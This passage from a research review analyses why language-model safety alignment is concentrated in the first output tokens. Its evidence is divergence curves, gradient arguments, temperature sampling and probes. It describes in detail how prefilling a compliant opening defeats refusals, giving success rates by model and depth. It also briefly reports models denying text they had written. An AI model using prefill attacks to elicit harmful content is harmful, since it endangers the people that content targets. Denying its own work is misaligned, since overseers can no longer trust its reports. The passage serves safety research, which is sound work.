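| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

Without a prefill, the safety-trained chat versions gave harmful answers to 0% and 2.1% of the requests. Prefilling five words therefore brought the base models' rate of harmful answers close to that of the chat versions.

This is probably because people who write "I apologize, but I cannot" rarely go on to do what they have just declined, and a base model learns this pattern from ordinary text. "I apologize" alone may have had a weaker effect because it can also begin other kinds of text, such as an apology for a late reply.

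The experiment shows that safety training could make a model appear safe just by raising the probability of a refusal opening and relying on pre-training for the rest. It doesn't show that real safety training works this way. Qi and colleagues rely on the divergence curve for that claim. The judge also counted only harmful answers, so a base model that apologised and then went off topic would have scored as well as one that refused properly.

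### The pattern in newer models

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, measured the divergence for Llama-3.1-8B, a model from 2024, on the same benchmark. The divergence fell from about 1.8 at the first tokens to about 0.5 near the twentieth. They measured it as the model generated text, so the curve is not strictly comparable with the one measured on fixed harmful answers. The divergence near the twentieth token was still more than a quarter of its initial value, so safety training changed this model mostly, but not only, in the first few tokens.

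They also counted the tokens to which the base model gave a higher probability than the chat model did, for both harmful prompts and ordinary instructions. The count fell from 45 at the first positions to 35 after the fifteenth for harmful prompts, and from 30 to 25 for ordinary instructions. The most frequent tokens were line breaks, brackets and other formatting, with few openly harmful words. Some of the change at the start of an answer therefore concerns style more than safety. The base model was Llama 3.1 and the chat model was Llama 3, so some of the gap may come from differences between the two releases.

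A newer model shows the same sharpening on mathematics. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-4-31B on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The base version spread its probability over many first tokens, while the tuned version put nearly all of it on one. The researchers then made each version start with tokens it ranked lower. The base version's accuracy fell from 70% with its top-ranked token to 55% with its twentieth, but the tuned version's accuracy hardly changed.

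A model can be almost certain of its first token even when the quality of its answer doesn't depend on that token. A high divergence at token 1 therefore doesn't by itself show that token 1 determines whether a model refuses.

Refusals by current chat models still tend to have recognisable openings. Howard and colleagues compiled a list of refusal openings for each of their seven models, partly from the model's own answers. Under greedy decoding, about 80% of Qwen2.5-7B's refusals began with an opening on its list, as did 90% of Qwen3.8-27B's and 97% of Gemma-4-12B's. Of the 8,512 refusals by the seven models, only 31 opened as if the model were going to comply and then explicitly declined.

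In October 2026, *ShallowDefend* still described safety alignment in current models as known to be shallow. It cites the 2024 work for this, so it is better evidence that the field agrees than that the newest models show the same curve.

### What the training examples leave out

Qi and colleagues attribute the pattern to the two usual stages of safety training, neither of which is designed to teach the model to stop partway through a harmful answer. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce example answers. The example for a harmful request is entirely a refusal, because a person wouldn't naturally write half of a harmful answer and then decline. The model therefore gets no examples of what to do after it has begun to comply.

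In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model writes its own answers, and a second model trained on human preferences scores them. This could reward a late refusal, but only if the model writes one. If a partly trained model started to comply with 4% of harmful requests and switched to refusing partway through one in every thousand of those answers, only 4 in 100,000 answers to harmful requests would contain a late refusal for the training to reinforce. That number falls further as the model gets better at opening with a refusal.

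*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) gives indirect evidence for this sampling limit. The researchers trained models in an environment where reinforcement learning could lead to harmful exploitation. Two base models with about 7 billion parameters learned much of this behaviour, while chat models of the same size learned little or none. The researchers infer that safety training had made the behaviour too rare for reinforcement learning to find and strengthen. Reinforcement learning would likewise fail to strengthen late refusals if a model hardly ever produces them.

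A third method, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. In *Shallow Preference Signals*, a different group, Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025), cut such answers off at various points and trained models on the shortened answers. They found that the signal distinguishing the preferred answer is often concentrated in its early tokens.

For a harmful request, the pair might be a refusal and a compliant answer, which differ from the first word. DPO rewards the model for widening the gap between their log-probabilities beyond what it was before training. In the invented example above, the change at token 1 raises the refusal's log-probability by 2.95 and lowers the compliant answer's by 3.17, so the gap widens by 6.1 without any change at later tokens.

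### Why the later words of a refusal teach little

A model doesn't learn to refuse after it has started to comply because its training data lacks examples of this. It is less obvious why training on refusals that can be hundreds of tokens long changes mainly the first few output tokens. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) explains this by how much each token changes the model during training.

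Supervised fine-tuning lowers a loss, which for a token with probability $p$ is $-\log p$. If $z$ is the logit of that token, then

$$\frac{\partial(-\log p)}{\partial z} = -(1-p)$$

so the training example pushes the logit up with a strength of $1-p$. Suppose the base model gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.05 at the start of an answer. The push is then 0.95. If the model gives "cannot" a probability of 0.99 after "I'm sorry, but I", the push is only 0.01, because the model already expects the word.

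Lyu and colleagues call the underlying property autoregressive consistency, meaning that a model tends to continue an answer in the direction it has taken. Their proof assumes a strong version of this property. For each training answer, refusal or harmful, and any small number $\epsilon$, there is a position $t_c$ after which the base model gives each remaining token of the answer a probability above $1-\epsilon$. This assumption is useful only if $t_c$ comes early, since any finite answer meets it when $t_c$ is the last token.

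The lemma that follows says that a confident prediction is hard to change. Let $A$ be the matrix of derivatives of the next-token probabilities with respect to the logits, and let $p$ be the probability of the token that comes next. After $t_c$,

$$\|A\|_F^2 \le 1 - p^2 < 2\epsilon$$

where $\|A\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries. With $\epsilon = 0.01$, the sum is below 0.02.

The next step goes from logits to weights. If a unit change in the weights can change the logits by at most $C$, it can change the probabilities by at most about $C\sqrt{2\epsilon}$. In an answer of $T$ tokens, the tokens after $t_c$ then contribute at most

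$$(T - t_c)\,\frac{C\sqrt{2\epsilon}}{1-\epsilon}$$

to the gradient of supervised fine-tuning. A similar bound holds for DPO, where it also covers the rejected answer. Once a harmful answer is under way, the base model is confident about its next tokens too, so DPO can at first do little to make them less likely.

The theorem extends this from one training step to many. Each step leaves the late predictions almost as confident as before, so the next step has little effect on them either. If the steps are small enough in total, the late predictions stay within any chosen distance of the base model's.

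That condition explains part of the result, because a model whose weights barely move will keep most of its predictions anyway. The theorem also limits only the change at late tokens, and Lyu and colleagues assume that training succeeds at the early ones.

When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat on harmful answers, the loss and gradients were much larger at the first few tokens than at later ones. Predictions at those tokens also moved furthest from the original model's. The $1-p$ argument predicts the largest gradients there because a chat model gives a compliant opening a low probability.

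### Measured probabilities are nearer one half than one

Lyu and colleagues checked their assumption on 256 harmful instructions, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer. For the base versions of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the average probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions, then levelled off at around 0.5. They say this supports only a "soft" version of the assumption, but argue that 0.5 is already high for open-ended text, where many wordings are possible.

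The proof fails when $\epsilon$ is changed to 0.5. The lemma then shows only that $\|A\|_F^2$ is below 1, which is true of every possible prediction. The push from a later token also averages 0.5, about half the 0.95 at the first token. One refusal that Qi and colleagues quote from Llama-2-7B-chat is 325 tokens long, and more than 300 pushes of about 0.5 could easily outweigh a handful of strong ones at the start.

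A weaker argument may still hold, because pushes from different examples can cancel out. Suppose that after "I cannot", half of the training refusals continue with "help" and half with "assist", and the base model gives each word a probability of 0.5. An example with "help" pushes that word's logit up by 0.5, and an example with "assist" pushes it down by 0.5. On average, the push on a word's logit is

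$$q - p$$

where $q$ is how often the word follows in the training data and $p$ is the probability that the model gives it. What matters, then, is whether the base model's predictions match the refusals in the training data, however uncertain those predictions are. At token 1 they do not match, since nearly all the examples begin with a refusal and the base model rarely expects one.

We cannot tell from average probabilities whether the match is good at later tokens. To test this, we would compare the base model's predictions after a refusal opening with the words that follow in the training data. If a developer's refusals have a distinctive style, the match will be imperfect and training will change the later tokens somewhat. This could be one reason the divergence that Bach and colleagues measured levelled off at 0.5 instead of falling to zero.

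### Reinforcement learning and the point where harm is settled

Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, gives an argument for reinforcement learning, where a scorer rates only complete answers. Let $h_t$ be the expected harm after $t$ tokens, averaged over the ways in which the model might finish the answer. Young proves that position $t$ contributes

$$G_t = \mathbb{E}_{y_{<t}}\Big[\text{Cov}\big(h_t,\ \nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

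to the gradient of expected harm. The covariance is taken over the possible choices of token $t$, so a position matters only if that choice affects how harmful the answer is likely to be.

The first token can account for a lot of the variance in expected harm if "Sorry" leads to an expected harm of 0.02 and "Here" to 0.90, but the twentieth accounts for none if expected harm is 0.90 whichever token is chosen. Young calls the last position that affects expected harm the harm horizon. The paper also shows that when the penalty on harm is small, the divergence from the base model at each position is at most proportional to the variance that position accounts for. This would produce a curve like the one Qi and colleagues measured.

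Young concludes that standard objectives cannot produce deep alignment, however well the optimisation works. This depends on how the scorer treats late refusals. The objective in the paper adds $\lambda$ times the expected harm to the divergence from the base model and looks for the minimum. For a model flexible enough to represent any distribution, the solution is

$$P^*(y) \propto P_{\text{base}}(y)\,e^{-\lambda\,\text{Harm}(y)}$$

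Suppose a base model opens with a refusal 5% of the time, a refusal has harm 0, and any answer that starts to comply has harm 1. With $\lambda = 6$, the best model opens with a refusal about 96% of the time, since $0.05/(0.05 + 0.95e^{-6}) \approx 0.96$. After a compliant opening, every continuation has the same harm, so the exponential factor cancels and the model's predictions are exactly those of the base model, which makes the alignment perfectly shallow.

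Suppose the scorer gives harm 0 to an answer that starts to comply and then refuses, and the base model refuses after one compliant start in a thousand. By the same formula, the best model would refuse after 29% of compliant starts. The objective can therefore reward deep alignment if a late refusal still reduces harm. The obstacle would then be that training hardly ever samples a late refusal.

Young's result about the divergence at each position also assumes that each position has its own parameters. A real model uses the same weights at every position, so training on the first token can change predictions at the twentieth even if the twentieth contributes no gradient.

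### Does the gradient fade with distance?

Bach and colleagues give a different reason why safety training changes mostly the first few tokens. They say that early tokens have shorter chains of dependency, so gradients are stronger there and weaken towards later tokens. They add that early tokens influence every later prediction, so the computation at early positions receives gradients from many parts of the loss.

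The first part of this explanation is doubtful for a transformer, because every token passes through the same number of layers, and during training the loss at token 200 affects the prediction of that token as directly as the loss at token 1 affects the prediction of token 1. The second part is correct, but the extra gradients improve later predictions, so they don't obviously explain why the predictions at early positions change most.

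The two accounts also make different predictions. If distance weakens the gradient, fine-tuning should mostly change early tokens, whatever the examples contain. If predictability weakens it, as Lyu and colleagues argue, a surprising word should produce a strong gradient wherever it occurs. Training on refusals with an unexpected passage after 50 tokens would test which account is right. The sharpened first token of Gemma-4-31B on maths problems fits both, because the token comes early and a base model may not expect a standard opening.

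### Refusals without the stock opening

If refusal depended entirely on the stock opening, a model that failed to produce it would usually comply. One way to test this is to raise the temperature, which makes the most likely opening less likely without changing the prompt or the weights.

Howard and colleagues took the prompts that each of seven models refused under greedy decoding and sampled ten answers to each prompt at several temperatures. At a temperature of 2.0, an average of 91.9% of the answers were still refusals, ranging from 84.0% to 97.9% across models and datasets. The rest included compliant answers and some incoherent text.

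The wording changed much more than the outcome did. For harmful prompts, Qwen2.5-7B gave 10,190 sampled answers at each temperature.

| Answer | Temperature 1.0 | Temperature 1.5 | Temperature 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal with a stock opening | 72.5% | 61.7% | 47.3% |
| Refusal in other words | 23.1% | 32.2% | 45.2% |
| Coherent answer that is not a refusal | 4.3% | 5.6% | 6.2% |
| Incoherent or unclear | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.2% |

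When the temperature was raised from 1.0 to 2.0, refusals with a stock opening fell by 25 percentage points, but coherent non-refusals rose by only 2 points. Among refusals, the share with a stock opening fell from 75.8% to 51.1%. One refusal without a stock opening began "I'm here to provide helpful and legal advice".

Howard and colleagues also sampled more answers from the same model to 91 harmful JailbreakBench prompts for which its greedy answer began with a listed refusal opening. At a temperature of 2.0, 57% of the samples repeated the first four greedy tokens, 19% used a different listed opening, and 24% had no listed opening. Most of the answers without a listed opening must have been refusals too, because the model kept 93.4% of its refusals on this benchmark at the same temperature in the main experiment, though the prompts and samples were not exactly the same.

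The model's tendency to refuse doesn't depend on one phrase. One explanation is that each new token attends to the prompt again, so even if the model doesn't start with "I'm sorry", the refusal signal in the prompt can still lead it to decline in other words. Alternatively, safety training may have raised the probability of many cautious openings. Both explanations are compatible with shallow alignment, because a model can begin a different refusal within its first few tokens, but they count against the stronger idea that refusal depends on the stock phrase.

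These survival rates also depend on the sampling method. Every model's sampler discarded unlikely tokens before each draw, and Qwen2.5-7B's kept at most the 20 most likely. High temperatures mostly produce nonsense without a suitable cut-off. In a pilot with Llama-3.1-8B's default settings, 99.97% of the answers at temperature 2.0 were incoherent, so Howard and colleagues gave that model a different cut-off.

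### How often one of ten answers complies

Even with a survival rate of 91.9% for single answers, a model refuses many prompts only some of the time. Howard and colleagues counted the refused prompts for which at least one of the ten sampled answers was coherent and not a refusal.

| Model | Temperature 1.0 | Temperature 1.5 | Temperature 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.2% | 5.9% | 15.6% |
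| Gemma-4-12B | 6.8% | 10.1% | 14.5% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 10.5% | 15.8% | 20.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 10.9% | 14.9% | 20.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 14.2% | 18.6% | 28.4% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 16.9% | 25.8% | 38.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.2% | 21.7% | 25.1% |

The models had refused all of these prompts under greedy decoding. When a model samples its answers, the prompt determines the probability of refusal, so the outcome can vary between attempts, even at the ordinary temperature of 1.0. Some of the prompts were harmless requests that the model had refused by mistake, so complying with them was not a safety failure.

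The probability also differs widely between prompts. At a temperature of 2.0, 6.2% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers to harmful prompts were coherent non-refusals. If every prompt had the same 6.2% chance on each attempt, the share with at least one such answer in ten would be

$$1 - (1 - 0.062)^{10} \approx 47\%$$

The measured share was 25.1%, for a slightly larger set of prompts that included some harmless ones. The non-refusals must therefore come mostly from a minority of prompts, while the model refuses most of the others on every attempt. For that minority, even a perfect probe on the last prompt token could predict only the probability of refusal, because the outcome still depends on which tokens the model samples.

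## Whether a model reconsiders after it has begun to comply

In late reconsideration, a model begins to comply and then switches to refusing. If safety training mostly changes the first few output tokens, such switches should be rare.

Chat models seldom start to comply with a request that they normally refuse, so researchers prefill the response with the start of a compliant answer. Let $R(d)$ be the rate at which the model goes back to refusing after a prefill of $d$ tokens, so that $R(0)$ is the ordinary refusal rate. $R(d)$ would stay close to $R(0)$ at any depth if the model's safety alignment were deep, but would drop within a few tokens if it were shallow.

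### Refusal rates by output depth

In 2024, Qi and colleagues measured an early version of this curve on the chat versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, using the same 330 harmful answers as for their divergence curve. They supplied the first few tokens of each answer and had GPT-4 judge what the models wrote next. As they supplied more tokens, the share of continuations judged harmful rose quickly from near zero to over 50%.

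In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) extended the test to newer models and to points much deeper in the answer. Strong models rarely write long harmful answers, so they fine-tuned a GPT model until it complied with every request in four benchmarks of harmful requests. Its answers averaged over 3,500 tokens. The researchers gave the model under test the first $d$ tokens of one of these answers, let it write 50 more, and searched those 50 for refusal phrases.

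On AdvBench, the refusal rates of several open-weight models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss, fell from about 100% with no prefill to below 10% with a 25-token prefill. The refusal rate of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 fell more slowly but was below 25% with a 100-token prefill. With longer prefills, of up to 2,500 tokens, its rate fell to between 0% and about 15%, depending on the benchmark.

A model that doesn't refuse may drift off topic instead of giving a harmful answer, so Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, checked the answers of a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. A prefill of a few words cut its refusals of harmful prompts from 100% to 3%, and 94% of the remaining answers were coherent and harmful. The same prefill had somewhat less effect on two larger models, cutting refusals from 98% to 24% in Qwen2.5-7B and from 100% to 15% in Phi-3-medium (14 billion parameters).

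Researchers have made fewer measurements by depth on the newest models. In *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026) found that prefills could still elicit harmful answers from every open-weight model they tested.

Outside researchers can no longer run the test in this form on newer Claude models. Anthropic used to recommend prefills in its documentation for skipping preambles or enforcing an output format, though it did not offer them with extended thinking. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* state that Claude Opus 4.6, launched on 5 February 2026, does not support prefilling, but give no reason. The curve that Zhang and colleagues measured for Claude Sonnet 4 describes a model that Anthropic scheduled for retirement from its interface on 15 June 2026.

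### Starting the assistant's turn again

Zhang and colleagues brought the refusals back by inserting a second copy of the post-instruction tokens, which they call the assistant header, in the middle of a harmful answer, as if the assistant were starting a new one. They then let the model write up to 20 tokens.

The table shows the results for Gemma-2-9B after 500 tokens of a harmful answer.

| What happens after 500 tokens | AdvBench | JailbreakBench | HEx-PHI | StrongREJECT |
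|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model simply continues, and refuses | 0.4% | 0.0% | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| It receives a new header, and refuses | 90.8% | 85.0% | 79.2% | 93.6% |
| It receives a question about whether its answer was harmful, and flags it | 99.2% | 95.0% | 95.0% | 98.7% |
| A probe on the new header classifies the answer as harmful | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.7% | 100.0% |

Anthropic's interface gave no access to the template, so the header for Claude Sonnet 4 was approximated with an extra assistant message containing only the word "assistant". This restored the refusal rate to over 95% on AdvBench, even after 500 tokens, and to at least 90% at every depth on all four benchmarks.

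The header rarely makes a model refuse harmless requests. When Zhang and colleagues inserted it into Gemma's answers to ordinary questions in mathematics, coding and general knowledge, the model refused in at most 0.6% of cases on each of seven benchmarks. The rate was higher, at 6.2%, on XSTest, whose harmless prompts sound alarming.

These restored refusals are consistent with shallow alignment. After a new header, the model predicts the first token of an answer, which is where safety training had its largest effect. The experiment also shows that the model can still refuse with 500 tokens of harmful text in its context, as long as it is not in the middle of an answer.

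One of Kwon's control experiments suggests that interrupting a prefilled answer causes much of the return to refusal. Kwon replaced the hidden state at the start of the answer with the average state for harmful prompts, and Qwen2.5-1.5B went back to refusing every time. But the average state for harmless prompts had the same effect at every layer. The model could still attend to the original request, so it needed no new evidence of harm to refuse.

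### Where the harm is readable during the answer

To see what the model represents while it writes, Zhang and colleagues trained linear probes to separate harmful answers from harmless ones up to 500 tokens into the answer. They compared probes that read the hidden state at the last token the model had written with probes that read it at a token of a newly inserted header. Across the Llama, Gemma, Mistral, Qwen, DeepSeek and gpt-oss models, the header probes exceeded 99.5% accuracy on validation data, while the probes on the last written token were less accurate at every layer. The header probes were nearly perfect across a broad band of middle layers.

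The last written token may be a poor place to look because it could be "the" in one answer and "bottle" in another, whereas the header is the same in every answer. The last token's hidden state must also mainly help predict the next word. The type of token matters too, since header tokens worked better than an inserted line break.

Zhang and colleagues found evidence for the same conclusion inside Gemma 2. They tracked seven features, or interpretable units of the model's computation, chosen for their association with refusal. These features were almost inactive throughout a harmful answer and became strongly active on the inserted header. The evidence comes from a single prompt, and the tool that extracted the features had been trained on Gemma's base version.

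According to the paper's appendix, all the harmful answers in the training data came from the fine-tuned GPT model, and the harmless ones came from two public datasets. A probe could therefore have learned to recognise that model's exhaustive style. The tests with deep prefills can't rule this out, because the same model wrote the prefills.

Zhang and colleagues also ran a more convincing test, using adversarial prompts that got past the models' refusals so that each model wrote the harmful answer itself. A probe that only detected GPT's style would not have caught harmful text written by Gemma. On average over four types of such prompts, 76.5% succeeded against Gemma-2-9B, but only 2.0% went undetected when the researchers inserted a header every 25 tokens and applied the probe. On XSTest, the probe wrongly flagged 0.4% of the harmless prompts. After the models were trained further on harmful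 answers, the probe still detected about 90% of harmful continuations in Gemma and nearly 100% in Llama-2-7B.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model's safety judgment persists during a harmful answer but is inaccessible. Part of this is true by construction, since a prefill can't alter the prompt's hidden states. But adding the header makes the model run all its layers on new tokens that attend to the request and to everything written since, so the judgment may form only then. The probe shows that the model can recognise the harm when the context calls for a new answer, but not that it was making this judgment at each word while it complied.

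### Why hidden states can look entangled before the answer starts

Zhang and colleagues also report that harmful and harmless cases overlap at depth zero, just before the answer begins, and become easier to separate as the answer grows. This seems to contradict the finding that probes on the last prompt token predict harm or refusal almost perfectly.

One difference is the prompts. Kwon's harm probe for Qwen2.5-1.5B had an AUROC of 0.996 in separating AdvBench requests from ordinary Alpaca instructions, but 0.79 in separating unsafe from safe prompts in XSTest. Zhang and colleagues took prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations, and WildJailbreak, which includes harmless prompts that imitate jailbreaks. Those harmless prompts should be at least as hard to tell from harmful ones as the safe prompts in XSTest are.

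But harder prompts can't be the whole explanation, because the refusal classifiers of Howard and colleagues were nearly perfect at the same position on prompts from WildJailbreak. Those classifiers predicted whether each model would refuse, whereas the labels in the other study described how harmful the coming answer was. At depth zero the model hasn't started that answer, and the same request could lead to a harmful or a harmless one.

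The evidence for entanglement is also weak. It is a t-SNE plot of one layer of Llama-3.1-8B. This kind of plot compresses thousands of dimensions into two. The method is designed to keep neighbouring points together, and it can lose a direction that cleanly separates two groups in the full space. The accuracies printed on the plot come from a classifier that used only the two plotted coordinates.

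The header probes allow a rough check. Zhang and colleagues took 600,000 training examples from 30,000 conversations, or 20 depths per conversation. If depth zero was one of the 20 and the validation data had the same mix, then an overall error below 0.5% leaves room for an error of at most

$$20 \times 0.5\% = 10\%$$

at depth zero. The two groups would then be largely separable there, despite the overlap in the plot. If sampling began at token 25 instead, this bound does not apply. Either way, a plot of two coordinates can't overturn probes that use the whole hidden state.

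### What keeps a compliant answer going

If the model still represents the request as harmful, something must outweigh that representation. Kwon tested whether the model keeps complying because it keeps attending to the prefill. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, Kwon blocked the first nine generated tokens from attending to the prefilled tokens. As a control, Kwon removed the same amount of attention to other parts of the prompt. Kwon counted refusals by phrase matching and used a separate measure to count answers with step-by-step harmful content.

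| Blocked attention | Refusals | Harmful content |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 51% |
| To the prefill, from early tokens | 24% | 18% |
| To the prefill, from late tokens | 4% | 53% |
| To the prefill, from the whole answer | 29% | 3% |
| The same amount to other parts of the prompt, from early tokens | 1% | 50% |

The early part of the answer therefore depends on the prefill, while the later part no longer requires attention to it, presumably because the model's own words now provide the same context. The last two columns also show that counting only refusals can mislead. When Kwon blocked attention throughout the answer, only 29% of answers became refusals, but harmful content almost disappeared, so most answers were neither refusals nor harmful.

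Kwon then repeated the test on the base version of the model. Blocking early attention to the prefill cut harmful content from 64% to 25%, while the control left it at 64%. In the 7-billion-parameter base model, the same block cut it from 68% to 30%. A base model has no trained refusal for the prefill to suppress, so the prefill's effect must come largely from ordinary text prediction. Some of the drop may have occurred because the text drifted off topic. Kwon's coherence check measures repetition, so fluent but aimless text would pass it.

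Safety training leaves the chat model with some tendency to refuse even after the prefill, but it is usually too weak to stop the model from complying. When blocking attention made the compliant continuation less likely, 24% of the lost probability went to refusal words in the chat model, compared with 3% in the base model.

The further an answer has gone toward complying, the harder it is to reverse. Kwon added a harm direction to the hidden states of the prefill and the early answer, at a fixed strength. This returned 86% of answers to refusal after the shortest prefill, but only 6% to 12% after a longer and more specific one. Adding the direction only to the tokens the model wrote itself restored at most 3% of refusals, so the prefill tokens had to be included. The strength of the harm signal also matters when refusal and compliance are closely balanced. With a weaker prefill, the model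 refused 41 requests and answered 29, and the harm probe's score on the prompt predicted which ones it refused with an AUROC of 0.63 to 0.72.

A richer intervention worked better. Kwon took the average hidden state of early tokens in ordinary refusals, subtracted the average for early tokens in prefilled answers, and added the difference to new prefilled answers. This raised refusals from almost none to 74%, compared with 0% for a random vector of the same size. Adding the difference at only one token restored 13%. The difference comes from positions where the model was writing a refusal, so it may carry the wording as well as the decision. It carries more than wording, however, because on harmless requests it raised refusals only from 12% to 18%.

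### Sentence boundaries and the competition with refusal

The same tendency appears in a much larger model on questions where nothing is at stake. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose between two options, such as indie games and blockbuster games. They kept only the questions that a model answered the same way across seven rewordings. They then began the model's answer with about 25 words arguing for the other option, cut off mid-sentence.

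Claude Opus 4.5 mostly went along with the inserted text. In 12% of cases, it returned to its own preference without calling the text foreign. In another 28%, it followed the text but attributed it to someone else when asked. Its detection rate was at most about 35% for any type of insertion, so it both noticed the insertion and returned to its preference in at most 7% of cases. Including the 12%, it reversed course in at most about a fifth of cases.

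In one printed example of such a reversal, Claude Opus 4.5, which normally prefers indie games, was given a prefill that praised blockbusters. The model continued the praise to the end of the paragraph and named some examples. It chose indie games only after a break, in a new sentence that began with "That said".

Grammar may explain the delay. In the middle of a sentence, the model assigns nearly all the probability to words that can continue it, and these rarely include "I cannot". Once the sentence ends, the next one can begin in many ways, including with "However" or "I". A constant tendency to refuse would therefore affect the output much more at the end of a sentence than in the middle.

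As a hypothetical example of this effect, suppose the logit of a refusal word is 9 below that of the leading continuation within a sentence, but only 3 below it at a sentence boundary. If these are the only two candidates, the probability of refusing is 0.01% within the sentence and 4.7% at the boundary. A stronger harm signal that adds 2 to the refusal logit raises these probabilities to 0.09% and 27%, so the same increase in the logit produces many more refusals at the boundary.

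The curves by output depth depend partly on how much of each continuation is examined. Suppose a model has a 4.7% chance of turning back at the end of each sentence, and its sentences are 25 tokens long. It then has two chances to turn back in a 50-token continuation, and 9% of answers return to refusal. In a 400-token continuation it has sixteen chances, and 54% return. Zhang and colleagues examined only 50 tokens, so their near-zero rates are stronger evidence against a quick return to refusal than against a slow one. A return is not inevitable, though, since they print examples in which Claude Sonnet 4 kept complying for 941 tokens and for more than 4,096.

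Their prefills also end at a set token count, often mid-sentence. Comparing prefills that end at a full stop with ones that end a few words earlier would test the explanation directly. A new assistant header may work so well because it starts a new turn, leaving the model no unfinished sentence to continue instead of refusing.

### Answers that change course without a prefill

A prefill supplies the opening words of a model's answer, so answers that open as compliance without one are a useful comparison. Of the 8,512 greedy refusals that Howard and colleagues collected, 31 opened this way. Two Claude models found them by reading the 766 refusals that the study's own decoding method had failed to recognise at least once. The other 7,746 had matched a known refusal opening every time, so few of them can have begun as compliance.

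In 99.3% of cases, the two annotators agreed on whether a model began to comply and then explicitly declined. Of the 31 answers that did this, Gemma-4-E2B wrote 13, Gemma-4-E4B 11, Llama-3.1-8B six and Qwen2.5-7B one. The other three models wrote none.

The model started declining after a median of 22 tokens, and within 64 tokens in 30 of the 31 cases. In 29 of the 31, it declined before giving any of the requested content. Typically it offered to help with something related, then said in the next clause or sentence what it could not do. Several Gemma answers used the same template of an offer, a remark about safety guidelines and a refusal. This looks more like a polite way of refusing than like reconsidering. In five cases, the refusal classifier on the last prompt token had confidently predicted the outcome before the answer began. Only the two answers that supplied part of the requested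 content before declining are good candidates for late reconsideration.

The annotators marked where the declining clause begins, so these answers can't be used to test whether refusals tend to begin at clause boundaries. The 128-token limit can hide later refusals, but this is less of a problem for polite offers, since nearly all the declines came in the first 64 tokens.

A larger gap is that the count starts from refusals. An answer that opened as compliance and never turned back is not among the 8,512, so 31 in 8,512 is not the rate at which models reconsider. The benchmark results allow a rough estimate. Each model received 1,300 harmful prompts, and together the seven failed to refuse 1,531 of 9,100. If all of those answers had opened as compliance, and all 31 late refusals were to harmful prompts, the models turned back in

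$$\frac{31}{31 + 1531} \approx 2\%$$

of the cases where they could have. The true rate could be higher, because some of the 1,531 answers probably deflected or moralised from the start. It could also be lower, because most of the 31 were never real compliance.

A model that starts to comply by itself may not have recognised the request as harmful, so this low rate does not necessarily show a failure to reconsider. Prefill experiments avoid this problem by using requests that the model normally refuses, for which the refusal signal should be strongest. The large fall in $R(d)$ in these experiments is therefore better evidence that models rarely recover.

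The refusals with compliant openings were also less stable than most. Howard and colleagues sampled ten answers to each of the 31 prompts at a temperature of 2.0. Of the 310 answers, 104 (34%) were coherent and did not refuse, including 31 that were harmful. Across all refused prompts, about 8% of sampled answers did not refuse. But refusals with other unusual openings were about as unstable, so the compliant opening may not be the cause.

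### Missing training, consistency or an artificial test

Models rarely return to refusal once they have begun to comply, possibly because safety training seldom shows them a half-finished harmful answer. Consistent with this explanation, models fine-tuned on examples of recovery return to refusal more often. But the lack of such examples only explains why training doesn't counter a model's tendency to continue the answer, not why the model has that tendency instead of, for example, drifting to another topic.

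The pressure for consistency explains that gap. Kwon found it in experiments that involved no safety training, and Claude Opus 4.5 followed inserted opinions about video games. The two explanations are compatible because pre-training creates this pressure, while safety training mostly acts at the start of the response, before the model has written anything to be consistent with.

A third possibility is that prefills are too strange for us to learn much from them. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the model had to continue text from a different model in a style it would never have used. Large models can sometimes detect inserted text. On the preference questions, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 9% to 35% of opposing insertions, depending on their type, and never flagged an answer that had not been altered.

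Noticing that a prefill was inserted does not seem to make a model resist it. Across models and types of insertion, the correlation between detecting a prefill and resisting it was only 0.08. Wang and colleagues found that a mismatch in style mainly affected detection, while a mismatch in preference mainly affected whether the model went back to its own answer. If the strangeness of the inserted text had a large effect, it would probably also make models return to their own answers more often, but even so, the measured rates of return are low.

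Models' claims about what they wrote are also unreliable outside these controlled questions. After Claude Opus 4.5 continued a transcript of its supposed misconduct, it denied writing the earlier turns 88% of the time, but there were no genuine transcripts of that kind for comparison. Claude Opus 4.6 denied writing most of its own successful coding work.

So the strangeness of prefills is a poor explanation for the drop in refusals, but it is a good reason not to treat $R(25)$ or $R(100)$ as the chance that a model would return to refusing after it began to comply without a prefill. Sampling offers a way to measure that chance. Even at a temperature of 1.0, the models that Howard and colleagues tested sometimes answered requests that they refused under greedy decoding. Many of those answers presumably began with compliant words in the model's own style. Cutting them off at different depths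 and sampling new continuations would give $R(d)$ without using text the model didn't generate.

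## Training and decoding methods that let refusal come later

A model that has started to comply could in principle switch to refusing at any token. If models rarely do, either the tendency to continue the text is too strong for training to overcome, or ordinary safety training never teaches them to switch. Several groups have tested this by training models to refuse partway through an answer, or by giving them a way to retract text they have already generated.

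### Recovery examples

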